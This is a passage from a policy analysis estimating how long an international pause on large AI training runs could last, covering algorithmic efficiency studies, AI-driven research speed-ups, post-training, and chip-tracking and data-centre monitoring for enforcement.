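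Retraining hundreds of language models would be very expensive, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), most of them at Epoch AI, estimated the rate statistically in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered results for more than 400 models from around 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. They had enough information to use about 231 models, dating from 2012 to 2023. The scores measured how well the models predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles and in the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text.

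They started from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size and its training data:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the error, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain however large the model became, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from the data. Adding parameters or text reduces the error, but each addition helps less than the one before.

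Ho and colleagues then added the date. In their version, a newer model performs as if it had more parameters and more text than it really has, and this bonus grows by a constant percentage each year. The fit gives one doubling time for the bonus in parameters, T_N, and another for the bonus in text, T_D. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add up, and the doubling time for efficiency as a whole, T_C, follows from

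1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

If the bonus in parameters doubled every 24 months and the bonus in text every 12, for example, efficiency would double every 8 months.

The researchers tried about 90 versions of this model and tested how well each predicted results left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given score halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

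### How far to trust the eight-month figure

Even if this study is right, its confidence interval is too wide to show whether a compute margin of 1,000 is enough for a ten-year pause. With that margin and constant hidden capacity, a pause would hold for 7 years at the central estimate, 3.7 years at the fast end of the interval and 11.9 years at the slow end.

Other versions of the model fit the data about equally well, and including them widens the range further. When Ho and colleagues pooled the ten best, the central estimate hardly moved, at 7.8 months, but the interval grew to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. Halving every 1.5 months would mean a 256-fold improvement each year. That is hard to believe, and the low figure mostly shows how loosely the data constrain the estimate.

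Measurement is difficult partly because developers were using much more compute while their methods were improving. Physical training compute doubled about every six months over this period. If a 2022 model beats a 2016 model, it is hard to tell from a statistical fit how much of the improvement came from better ideas and how much from size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this kind of bias might reduce the total measured progress by about a factor of ten. Spread over nearly a decade, that would only lower the yearly efficiency gain from a factor of about 2.8 to about 2.2.

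The most quoted number from the 2024 study, a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, is also an extrapolation from the trend. Ho and colleagues never observed a gain that large between any two models in their data. They add that their work gives no compelling evidence that anyone can train an extremely small model to match a much larger one by using every modern method.

They also checked whether the pace had changed by comparing the rate before and after several cutoff years. Progress looked much faster after the start of 2017 but only slightly faster after the other cutoffs, and their data were too noisy to detect a modest change. A constant r is therefore a reasonable simplification for those years. The study can't show whether it still is, and Amodei's account of AI progress speeding up drastically in 2026 suggests it may not be.

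### Where the gains came from

Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They ran ablations on a small modern language model, removing one improvement at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same score. The improvements included better ways of representing each word's position in a sentence and better procedures for adjusting the model's parameters.

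Most of these changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and their effects overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains would make the modern model 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the standard type of language network before 2017, but the measured gain was only a factor of 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues then included rough estimates from other papers for improvements they hadn't tested: a factor of 3 for better data, 2 for models that use only some of their parameters on each word, and 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into pieces. This brought the combined gain to about 76, leaving a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

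They found most of it by training models of different sizes. The transformer, the design that replaced the LSTM and underlies today's language models, improves more with each increase in compute. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly poor score, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The gap keeps widening because the error falls as a power of compute, and the transformer's exponent is larger.

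The researchers extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable 2023 model. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352 in efficiency. Correcting the rule for dividing compute between model size and training text contributes another factor of 3.7. The 2020 rule had recommended too little text, which wasted more compute as models grew. Everything else they included contributes a factor of 2.6. The product is about 3,360, or a factor of 2.1 a year from 2012 to 2023.

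That is well short of 22,000, and the real shortfall is probably larger. Gundlach and colleagues compare their eleven-year total with the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues calculated for 2014 to 2023. If efficiency doubled every eight months, it would improve about 93,000-fold over eleven years, which leaves a factor of 28 unexplained instead of 6.5. Better data might account for some of that gap, and the original estimate may have been too high.

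Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods produced a much smaller gain for small models. For models that take 10^16 FLOP to train, the gain may have been only 20-fold over the whole period, or about 1.3-fold a year. They estimate that chips improved faster, by 32-fold in ten years, or about 1.4-fold a year.

### What scale means for a secret training run

A secret training run large enough to threaten a pause would benefit from all the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured, so the small gains at small scale don't imply that a pause would hold much longer than the headline rate suggests. The small runs in these experiments were very small. A single H100 running at half speed performs 10^16 FLOP in about 20 seconds. The legal limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, 10^24 FLOP, is more than 70 times the compute that Gundlach and colleagues assign to a notable model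 of 2023.

A better reason to think the headline rate is too high for a pause is that the historical studies measured progress while compute budgets were growing, by about 4.1 times a year for notable models. If a method works better at larger scale, its measured benefit rises with budgets even if nobody discovers anything new. In the duration formula, by contrast, r is how quickly the compute needed for one fixed forbidden model falls, starting from today's best methods.

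Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of transformers that use the same methods and differ only in how much compute they get. Their efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. A cheater today would start with a transformer, so this sort of progress wouldn't help them and only new discoveries would.

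How much each discovery helps may then depend on how far the forbidden model's cost has already fallen. Suppose that a cheater can supply 10^24 FLOP and the forbidden model takes 10^27. Each new discovery doubles efficiency for a model that takes 10^24 FLOP, and the benefit doubles again for every tenfold increase in the compute that the model takes. (These numbers are invented.)

| Discoveries so far | Gain from the latest one | FLOP needed for the forbidden model | Compute margin |
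|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 10^27 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 16× | 6.3 × 10^25 | 63 |
| 2 | 6.9× | 9.0 × 10^24 | 9 |
| 3 | 3.9× | 2.3 × 10^24 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 2.6× | 9.0 × 10^23 | 0.9 |

The cheater can train the model after the fourth discovery. A forecaster who assumed that every discovery would be worth 16×, like the first, would expect the pause to fail at the third. One who had tested the discoveries only on models of 10^24 FLOP would assume a gain of 2× each time and expect the pause to last through nine. The frontier rate is somewhat too pessimistic in this example, while the small-scale rate is dangerously optimistic. Governments could make the same overoptimistic forecast if they measured efficiency only on small, legal models during a pause.

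Scale could also affect how many discoveries researchers make, because some methods look unimpressive in small experiments and researchers without large clusters might overlook them. How much a pause would slow research in this way is a separate question from how fast efficiency improved in the past.

### Objections to the scale finding

The experiments were tiny by current standards, with at most 29 million parameters per model. The curves had to be extrapolated across several powers of ten to reach the scale of 2023 models, which turns small errors in the exponents into large errors in the results. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference between the exponents by 25%, the transformer and the corrected data rule still accounted for most of the progress they could explain, but they warn that the exact multipliers could change.

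The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers spent years learning how to enlarge transformers well and hardly anybody has done the same for LSTMs. With better settings, an LSTM might keep up for longer, and the gap would then grow less with scale. Similarly, researchers long believed that one standard training procedure was much worse than another for transformers, until a 2025 experiment with better settings found very little difference.

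Other evidence on scale is mixed. Some earlier experiments found that changing a network's design barely affected the exponent, while one on speech recognition found, like Gundlach and colleagues, that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs. Ho and colleagues estimated that using a transformer is equivalent to having only about 7 times as much compute, with an interval from 3 to 46, and that this figure barely differs between 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP. But their model gave transformers and older networks the same exponents, so it could hardly have shown a difference. When they let the exponents change over time, the model fit the data about as well. The historical data therefore don't show whether the gains grow with scale.

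The scale finding is probably right in direction, because experiments support it and it explains much of an otherwise puzzling gap. The size of the effect is much less certain, and the study covers only innovations up to 2023.

### What the measurements leave out or mix in

Ho and colleagues counted better training data as an efficiency gain in their 2024 study because they couldn't tell whether newer models had better text or made better use of it. The creators of one recent dataset claim that it makes training ten times as efficient, although most older web datasets in the same comparison were within a factor of three of one another. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a September 2026 piece by Patel and Han, who argue that most progress in pretraining now comes from data. If so, inspectors have a problem, because a cheater can copy a dataset and counting chips won't reveal it.

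Some gains in training efficiency come from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on text written by a more capable "teacher" model. The new model then looks very efficient because nobody counts the compute used to train its teacher. During a pause, a cheater could learn from the best permitted models, which might help a lot at first, but no forbidden model would exist to learn from. An estimate of r that includes many distilled models is therefore likely to be too high for the final stage, when the cheater has to surpass every available teacher.

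On the other hand, Ho and colleagues left out gains from post-training and from techniques such as prompting a model to reason step by step, which lowers their estimate of progress. Ho and Berg (2025), cited by Gundlach and colleagues, estimate that the shift from conventional models to reasoning models was equivalent to using ten times more pretraining compute. Reasoning models take considerably more compute to run, so a cheater would have to use some of the hidden chips for that. Even so, a measurement that omits a tenfold gain is incomplete. Predicting Wikipedia text is also very different from the abilities that would make governments forbid a model, and those abilities may improve at a different rate.

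In the duration formula, improvements in chips belong in h, the growth of hidden capacity, and not in r. A forecaster who included them in both would count them twice. Counting FLOP keeps them out of r by design, whereas a study of the dollar cost of reaching a given capability would mix them with gains in training efficiency.

Some software is harder to classify. FlashAttention, a widely used program for one of the transformer's main steps, reduces training time and energy without changing the number of operations. It lets a fixed set of chips do more work each year, but this gain doesn't appear in studies that measure progress in FLOP. The chips' rated speed limits the gain. If a cheater's chips already run at half that speed, better software of this kind could at most double their output, unless the cheater also switched to less precise arithmetic.

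### Choosing a low, middle and high rate

A reader could test a claim about a pause using yearly efficiency factors of 1.5, 3 and 10. The last column of the table applies each factor for ten years to a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today, again with chips at half speed.

| Rate | r | Chips needed to train the model after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.5 | About 1,100 H100s for a year |
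| Middle | 3 | One H100 for about 13 months |
| High | 10 | One H100 for about three and a half minutes |

The low rate is the 76-fold total that Gundlach and colleagues found at small scale, spread over eleven years. It is a plausible guess for a decade of gradual refinement in which nobody finds a successor to the transformer. It is also close to the rate for image classifiers. Ho and colleagues report that in other areas of computing, better algorithms are often equivalent to doubling compute every one to two years, or a factor of 1.4 to 2 a year. The weakness of this rate is that past progress came in jumps.

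The middle rate, 3, is the 2024 study's estimate of 2.7 rounded up. The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues and Whitfill's correction both suggest a rate nearer 2, which would be a better choice for pretraining alone up to 2023. But those estimates leave out most of post-training and everything discovered since 2023, and 3 is also the slowest of the estimates that Barnett cites. This makes 3 the most reasonable starting point if research continues as usual.

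The high rate, a factor of ten a year, allows for gains that the historical studies miss. If the tenfold gain from reasoning models had taken two years, it would have added a factor of about 3.2 a year. Multiplying that by the middle rate gives 9.5. Ten is well within Barnett's range, which goes up to 60, and it leaves some room for AI systems that speed up the research.

With a margin of 1,000, the pause would end after three years if efficiency improved tenfold every year. A government therefore can't dismiss that rate just because it couldn't be sustained. A full decade of it is hard to believe, since the table implies that one chip could then train a frontier model in minutes.

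## How AI progress would continue during a pause

The middle rate of 3 describes years in which AI companies bought more chips, hired more researchers and tested whatever they liked. A pause would prevent much of that. But people would still have models that can do research, and some ways of improving a model need very little training. The rate during a pause could therefore be well below 3 or well above it.

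If researchers made the same discoveries at half the speed, a threefold gain would take two years instead of one, and the yearly factor r would be the square root of 3, or about 1.7. At double the speed, r would be 9.

### Research with fewer chips

Researchers test most new training methods by training models, so limits on chips also limit discovery, to a degree that depends on the size of the experiments. According to Scher, a 2025 study by Barnett found that developers came up with about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight H100s at half speed take about three days to do that much work. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave clusters twice that size unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight.

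That is half of the innovations, but they may account for more or less than half of the total gain. The transformer and the corrected data rule, which account for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, both help more at larger scale. Even so, Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) with a model that eight GPUs trained in three and a half days. The corrected data rule took more compute to find, because Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models of different sizes for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Limits on chips might have prevented the discovery of the data rule, but probably not of the transformer.

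Finding out whether an idea is good may take more compute than coming up with it. Scher cites people in the industry who say that many ideas do well in small experiments but disappoint in large models. A cheater who couldn't run intermediate tests would have to choose methods partly by guesswork and might waste a year-long secret run on a bad choice.

A cheater with many chips would have less of this problem. Someone with 10,000 hidden H100s could run 1,250 eight-chip experiments at once, although those chips couldn't train the forbidden model at the same time. Losing compute would therefore slow legal researchers and small cheaters more than it would slow a large secret project, which usually determines how long a pause can hold.

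Nobody outside the companies knows how much a shortage of compute slows frontier research, and Scher notes that studies disagree. As a rough indication, the AI Futures Project expects a one-year delay if companies move compute to serving customers. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of compute that goes to improving capabilities at 15%, starting in January 2027. That share is 64% in their example of a company's accounts, so the cap would cut it by more than three quarters. In their view, then, even a severe cut in research compute would delay progress by only a limited amount.

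The October report's plan, as Krueger describes it, would restrict research through the chips themselves, because nobody could use inference-only chips for experiments that involve training, even the small ones that the draft treaty's chip limits would miss. But unless the plan also covered gaming graphics cards, a few dozen of them could probably replace eight H100s in small experiments. Inference-only chips could also still run a model used to work out how to train its successor.

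### Fewer researchers and less sharing

Few people can advance frontier AI. Scher estimates roughly tens of thousands, though the number could be as low as a few thousand or as high as tens of millions, depending on who is counted. The draft treaty would require each country to prohibit certain research and prevent people from doing it, and Scher thinks the penalties could plausibly include prison. Most people and companies obey such laws, and investors would avoid funding the banned research. Scher informally guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, an estimate the paper calls speculative.

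The effect on r depends on how progress responds to effort. If a tenth of the effort produced a tenth of the progress, r would fall from 3 to about 1.1, and a compute margin of 1,000 would last 63 years. But progress might fall less than effort, because researchers often duplicate one another's work and the most productive ones might be the last to leave. If progress followed the square root of effort, a tenth of the effort would produce about a third of the progress, r would be about 1.4, and the same margin would last 20 years.

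Both figures make the ban look more effective than it would be, because the total worldwide effort matters less than the effort of the best-equipped cheater. A government running a secret project could pay its researchers well and promise them immunity from prosecution. It would mainly lose the discoveries it used to get free from everyone else.

How much help a secret project loses depends on what others publish or fail to protect. Scher expects that if the leading companies kept their methods secret, outsiders would have only what the open-source community knows, which may be several months behind. That would delay a secret project at the start but not slow it afterwards. Many of these secrets are also hard to protect because they are small pieces of knowledge.

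A ban on large training runs that leaves research legal could make this worse. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits on how well new models may predict text, which researchers measure as perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that companies under such limits would still have a reason to look for better methods, and would accumulate discoveries they weren't allowed to use. Somebody could steal or leak these discoveries, or a company could break the limit and use them all at once.

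Legal research during a pause can end up helping cheaters. Suppose a company improves its methods threefold a year for three years and keeps them secret. A government that then steals them gains a 27-fold improvement in a day, which cuts a margin of 1,000 to about 37.

### Checking a ban on research

This is one reason the draft treaty would restrict research as well as chips. The ban would mostly cover research that advances frontier capabilities, and possibly the design of better AI chips. It could also cover research that would undermine inspections, such as ways to train one model across many small, scattered clusters. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says only that limits on algorithmic progress may be necessary, depending on how capable AI already is.

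Scher examines how governments could check that others were obeying a ban, without trying to define the banned research. Governments doing the checking would have to deal with secret state projects, known companies that mostly obey the law, and rogue academics with few resources. The paper lists 28 possible mechanisms, grouped by what they target.

| Target | Number | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
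| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Research leaves few physical traces apart from chips and data centres |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated review of code, advance registration of research plans | Miss organisations that inspectors don't know about |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training code for new methods, monitoring what people ask models to do | Need much more development and miss hidden chips |
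| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Preventing the development or theft of models that can do AI research | Company security probably couldn't stop a well-resourced state |

Governments could use some of these methods almost immediately. They already know how to gather intelligence and interview officials, and a whistleblower scheme could copy the US Securities and Exchange Commission's, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising ways to find secret projects. But governments may not use the powers they have. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, and no member has ever done so.

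The mechanisms for declared chips are the furthest from ready. For example, inspectors might want to confirm which data went into a model, but the methods still need work. They might also want chips to block any model that could do forbidden research, but nobody can currently prove that a model lacks an ability, and the closest precedent, copy protection for films and music, has a poor record.

Code inspection seems especially useful for making a pause last. Inspectors or their software would check the code of training runs on declared clusters for methods that nobody had published before the pause. A cheater could still make discoveries on a small hidden cluster but couldn't apply them on a large declared one. Inspection wouldn't stop a cheater whose hidden cluster was also big enough for the final training run.

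Other mechanisms might work but still be a bad idea. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices and secure offices where phones are banned. The paper warns that a government could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that well-meaning officials could damage permitted work by writing the rules badly. Whistleblower schemes carry little of this risk, so there is a good case for starting with them.

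AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* disputes that governments have to wait years for better technology. It proposes that the United States and China put human inspectors inside each other's AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read company messages and work logs. If both governments wanted this, it could probably make large-scale cheating at known companies very difficult. It wouldn't help with laboratories unknown to inspectors, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest part of the problem. Scher is also unsure how easy it would be to verify a ban on research.

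### AI models as researchers

A ban on research works mostly by threatening people with prison, so it would be less effective against research done by AI models. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement comes into force. A secret project could then run enough copies of a capable model instead of recruiting rare experts.

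Suppose that 20,000 people work on frontier research and a ban reduces them to 1,000. A secret project that ran 19,000 copies of a model, each as productive as one person, would replace everyone who had left. (These numbers are invented, and the copies would still compete for chips to test their ideas on.)

In August 2026, the think tank IFP reviewed some evidence that models can already do this kind of work. Anthropic's researchers had found that their models significantly outperformed people at making AI training faster when both had the same limited time. On an open AI safety problem that involved proposing and testing hypotheses, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers improved it by 23%, with five to seven days each. The evidence conflicts on whether models that do well on separate tasks also speed up the whole field.

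The strongest evidence for a speed-up comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and had access to Anthropic's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

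In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. DeepMind's internal index of its models' capabilities had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment. By the end of November, however, The News International had reported that DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains.

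Both findings can be true, because they concern different companies and a broad index might barely reflect faster progress on tasks with clear goals. IFP notes that gains on problems with checkable answers may not carry over to messier work. It also found a similar conflict in August, when Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration.

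Both companies' figures describe how fast finished models improved, which depends on growing compute as well as better methods, so neither is a measurement of r. Suppose compute grows 4.1-fold a year and efficiency threefold, for a combined factor of about 12. Progress at twice that pace would mean a factor of about 150. If compute still grew only 4.1-fold, efficiency would have to improve about 37-fold a year, far more than the factor of 9 that comes from doubling the pace of efficiency gains alone. The 37-fold figure is probably too high, because the measured speed-up may be limited to tasks that suit AI training unusually well. But if models are improving twice as fast, the pause could still be much shorter than a doubling of the pace of efficiency gains would suggest.

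A pause would also weaken AI's effect on the speed of research. Anthropic's models could run experiments on Anthropic's chips, and better models kept replacing older ones. During a pause, the permitted models would stay roughly as good at research as they were on the first day, so AI could keep speeding up research, but the speed-up would mostly stop growing.

Short delays have a much weaker effect. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) models a rule that companies must wait 60 days before using a new model in their own research. It finds that the rule would delay superintelligence by about four months, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. After a pause of several years, the permitted models would be far behind those that companies would otherwise have built.

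The start date therefore matters a great deal. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) takes METR's report as substantial evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away and expects AI to dramatically accelerate AI research in 2027. If that is even roughly right, a pause that began in 2028 would leave much better AI researchers running on the permitted chips than one that began today.

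Governments could try to keep models out of AI research. The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, with auditors checking what the models do. The rule is meant for a slowdown and would be nearly useless in a long pause, since after nine months every permitted model would be old enough to use. The group also mentions a fixed limit on the capability of models used for research, which wouldn't expire.

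Scher considers screening every request to permitted models, but users could disguise research as something else. Running a model also takes so few chips that the screening would have to cover nearly every chip. Another option is to approve only models that are bad at AI research. Scher suggests that an agreement might limit code to 5% of a model's training data to stop companies from building better ones. Models trained this way would presumably be much worse at programming, one of the main things customers pay for.

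### Better models without a large training run

Besides finding better ways to train a forbidden model, developers can make a permitted model more capable. There are several methods for doing this, and a ban on large training runs covers some of them better than others.

Post-training is the most powerful of these. A developer gives an existing model many problems, such as programming tasks, and adjusts its parameters so that successful approaches become more likely. A ban on training can cover this, but a compute limit designed for new models would be far too high to restrict it. The draft treaty's separate limit for post-training, 10^23 FLOP, is still quite high, since sixteen H100s running at half speed could reach it in under five months. The limit would also have to apply to the total across successive rounds on the same model, because a developer could otherwise keep improving the model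 for years without exceeding the limit in any one run.

Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone could plausibly turn one of today's models into a superhuman AI researcher. Such a model could most likely find ways to build smarter systems even if the limit on text prediction stayed in force. They still support Pachocki's proposal because it would slow development and others could add to it later. But they think a durable slowdown will have to cover more than the first stage of training.

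A model can perform better without further training if it reasons for longer, or makes many attempts and keeps the best. A ban on training doesn't restrict these methods, and ordinary commercial progress makes them cheaper. If the cost of running a model halved every year, the same budget would buy 32 times as much reasoning after five years. The model wouldn't be 32 times as capable, since extra reasoning usually helps less and less, but it could gain some abilities that governments had meant to prevent.

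Better tools are even harder to regulate. Programmers can connect a model to search engines, databases and software that checks its work, or set up many copies to work together. None of this changes the model's parameters, and much of the software runs on ordinary computers. A law against such tools would have to distinguish those that make a model dangerously capable from the products that thousands of companies build.

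One option from the AI Futures Project is to make US companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. This would block more of these routes than a limit on training runs would, because companies would have no chips left for frontier training, post-training or running their own AI researchers.

The group sees two main weaknesses in this version of a pause. Companies might produce and stockpile training data beforehand, and their human staff could keep finding cheaper ways to run the models. The group also worries that, under a milder version of the rule, a company could have an outside firm use its models to generate training data and send it back. It suggests banning companies from buying AI-generated data or training on what their customers do.

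The rule has another gap because it governs who uses the chips but not what they use them for. A paying customer could ask a permitted model to design better training methods. This gap matters more for a global pause than for a short domestic one. The AI Futures Project calls the rule a stopgap, and over ten years governments would have to combine it with some control over what customers do.

### What happens to the middle rate

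How far r moves from 3 depends mainly on whether the pause covers research and whether it can prevent the use of AI models in research. The table gives rough illustrations for a margin of 1,000 and constant hidden capacity. The last column assumes that post-training, longer reasoning or a theft of secret methods also produces a one-time tenfold gain, which cuts the margin to 100.

| What happens during the pause | Pace of discovery | r | Years the pause holds | Years after a tenfold gain |
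|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments enforce limits on research, including research by AI | One third | 1.4 | 18.9 | 12.6 |
| Research is legal but short of chips, and AI adds little | One half | 1.7 | 12.6 | 8.4 |
| AI makes up for the missing chips and people | Unchanged | 3 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| AI speeds up research as much as METR's estimate might suggest | Double | 9 | 3.1 | 2.1 |

For a pause that bans only large training runs, 3 is still a reasonable middle value. The shortage of chips would lower the rate and AI models doing research would raise it, but nobody has measured either effect under a pause. Higher rates would be more likely if the pause began later. If governments also restricted research and could verify the restriction, about 1.5 would be a better guess, although the mechanisms for keeping AI models out of research are among the least ready.

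With a margin of 1,000, a pause can last ten years only if r stays at or below 2, so governments would have to cut the pace of discovery by a little over a third. If a cheater also got a single tenfold gain, r would have to stay below about 1.6, and the cut would have to be nearly 60%.

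## How much computing power could escape the pause

The compute margin of 1,000 has so far been an assumption. The real margin depends on how much hidden capacity a single cheater has, either in old chips that escaped the search or in new ones from a secret factory. Nobody has measured either source, but few companies make AI chips and analysts track their sales closely, so it is possible to put rough limits on both.

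Koopmanschap and Barten split enforcement into three tasks. Inspectors have to stop the owners of known chips from using them for forbidden training, make sure every new chip goes to a monitored site, and find existing chips that nobody has declared. The researchers then sorted the policies in eight proposals from 2024 and 2025, including the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, according to the task they serve.

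| Task | Kinds of policy proposed | Examples | If forbidden training needs fewer chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control known chips | 15 | On-site inspectors, cameras, rerunning declared jobs | Still works, at higher cost |
| Track new chips | 11 | Register of chip locations, factory inspections, export controls | Still works, though secret factories eventually become possible |
| Find undeclared chips | 8 | Satellites, electricity records, whistleblowers | Stops working |

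Most of these policies deal with chips that inspectors already know about. Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors and seven include a register of chip locations, but two have no policy for finding hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten consider finding these sites decisive for verification, because otherwise inspectors see only what owners choose to show them.

### Tracking new chips

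An AI chip passes through very few companies on its way to a data centre. The Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the finest circuits, using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins memory and processor. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored site, and that governments could halt production at any factory where inspectors could not do this.

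*AI breakout time* compares this supply chain with the one for uranium enrichment. Most centrifuge parts have at least one Western, one Chinese and one Russian supplier, whereas ASML has no competitor and depends on Carl Zeiss alone for its optics. ASML makes only about 60 EUV machines a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, so a missing machine would be much easier to notice than a missing chip.

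Like Krueger, Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that chips could be made in secret. They write that nobody can build a covert factory for frontier AI chips today and that this will probably remain true for some years. A small secret factory might become practical once training needs few enough chips. But it would still be easier to find than the data centre it supplied, so by then the search for hidden data centres would already have failed.

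A known factory whose government refuses inspections would be a bigger problem. China is the obvious case, since Huawei already designs AI chips in large numbers. According to PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, the Chinese toolmaker SMEE can't make EUV machines, and its older type of machine is generations behind. PauseAI campaigns for a pause, and China may have made progress since the group wrote this. Either way, inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones. Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

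### Counting the chips already sold

By the end of 2025 the industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which about 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The difference of about 4 million comes from an assumed three-month delay between sale and use. Those chips would have been in transit, in storage or waiting for installation, and an inspector who visited only working data centres would have missed them all.

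Inspecting only the leading AI companies would miss even more. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents. Much of the rest belongs to large cloud companies, which could hardly leave a major data centre off a declaration without many employees knowing.

Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that public information links 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips (about 78%) to the company that owns them. They write "chips", but the total matches Epoch AI's count in H100-equivalents. Of the rest, about 1.1 million are in the Chinese total, and 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. The researchers expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

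Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has located data centres that hold just 15% of the total, but it looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources. Under an agreement, owners would have to declare their chips, which would reveal where most of the rest are. Inspectors could then check the declarations against sales records.

That comparison would catch an owner who left out half a million chips, but probably not one who left out 10,000. Most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have 90% confidence intervals spanning about a factor of two. The estimates cover five chip designers and don't subtract chips that have worn out. Inspectors with access to company accounts could do much better, but a 1% error in the total would still be 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough to hide twenty clusters of 10,000. The accounts would be more useful for new chips,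 because a factory can register each one before shipping it.

Krueger's figure of more than 99.9% therefore assumes a far more thorough search than anyone has done from public information. The number of chips governments could miss while still meeting that figure also keeps rising. Global AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data. If that growth continued through 2026, the world now has about 60 million H100-equivalents, and 0.1% of that is 60,000.

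### Monitoring the declared data centres

Declared sites hold so much computing power that a short lapse in monitoring them could matter more than a hidden cluster. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data centre in late 2025 could do more than 20 such runs every month. If each run takes about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, that data centre could do as much training in ten days as 10,000 hidden H100s could in a year.

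Besides rerunning declared jobs, inspectors could measure electricity use to tell training from permitted work, because training draws power in a recognisable pattern over time. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this on simulated data for a whole facility. Their method detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Against the most effective disguise they tried, it detected at least 87% of runs over a full day.

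Measuring each chip separately can give better results. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current that a real GPU drew and flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including disguised training. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, monitoring a site with 10,000 GPUs would produce more than a thousand false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a second test to sort through them.

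Inspectors could cut the power to declared chips if monitoring left them in doubt. Koopmanschap and Barten think this last resort makes the problem of policing those chips solvable, at least technically. Most hidden capacity would then have to come from chips at undeclared sites.

### Finding the undeclared ones

A large data centre uses a lot of electricity and gives off a lot of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how distinctive these two signs are for data centres of different sizes.

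| H100-equivalents | Power | Outward signs | How many places are similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant unusually large for the building | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus some heavy industry |
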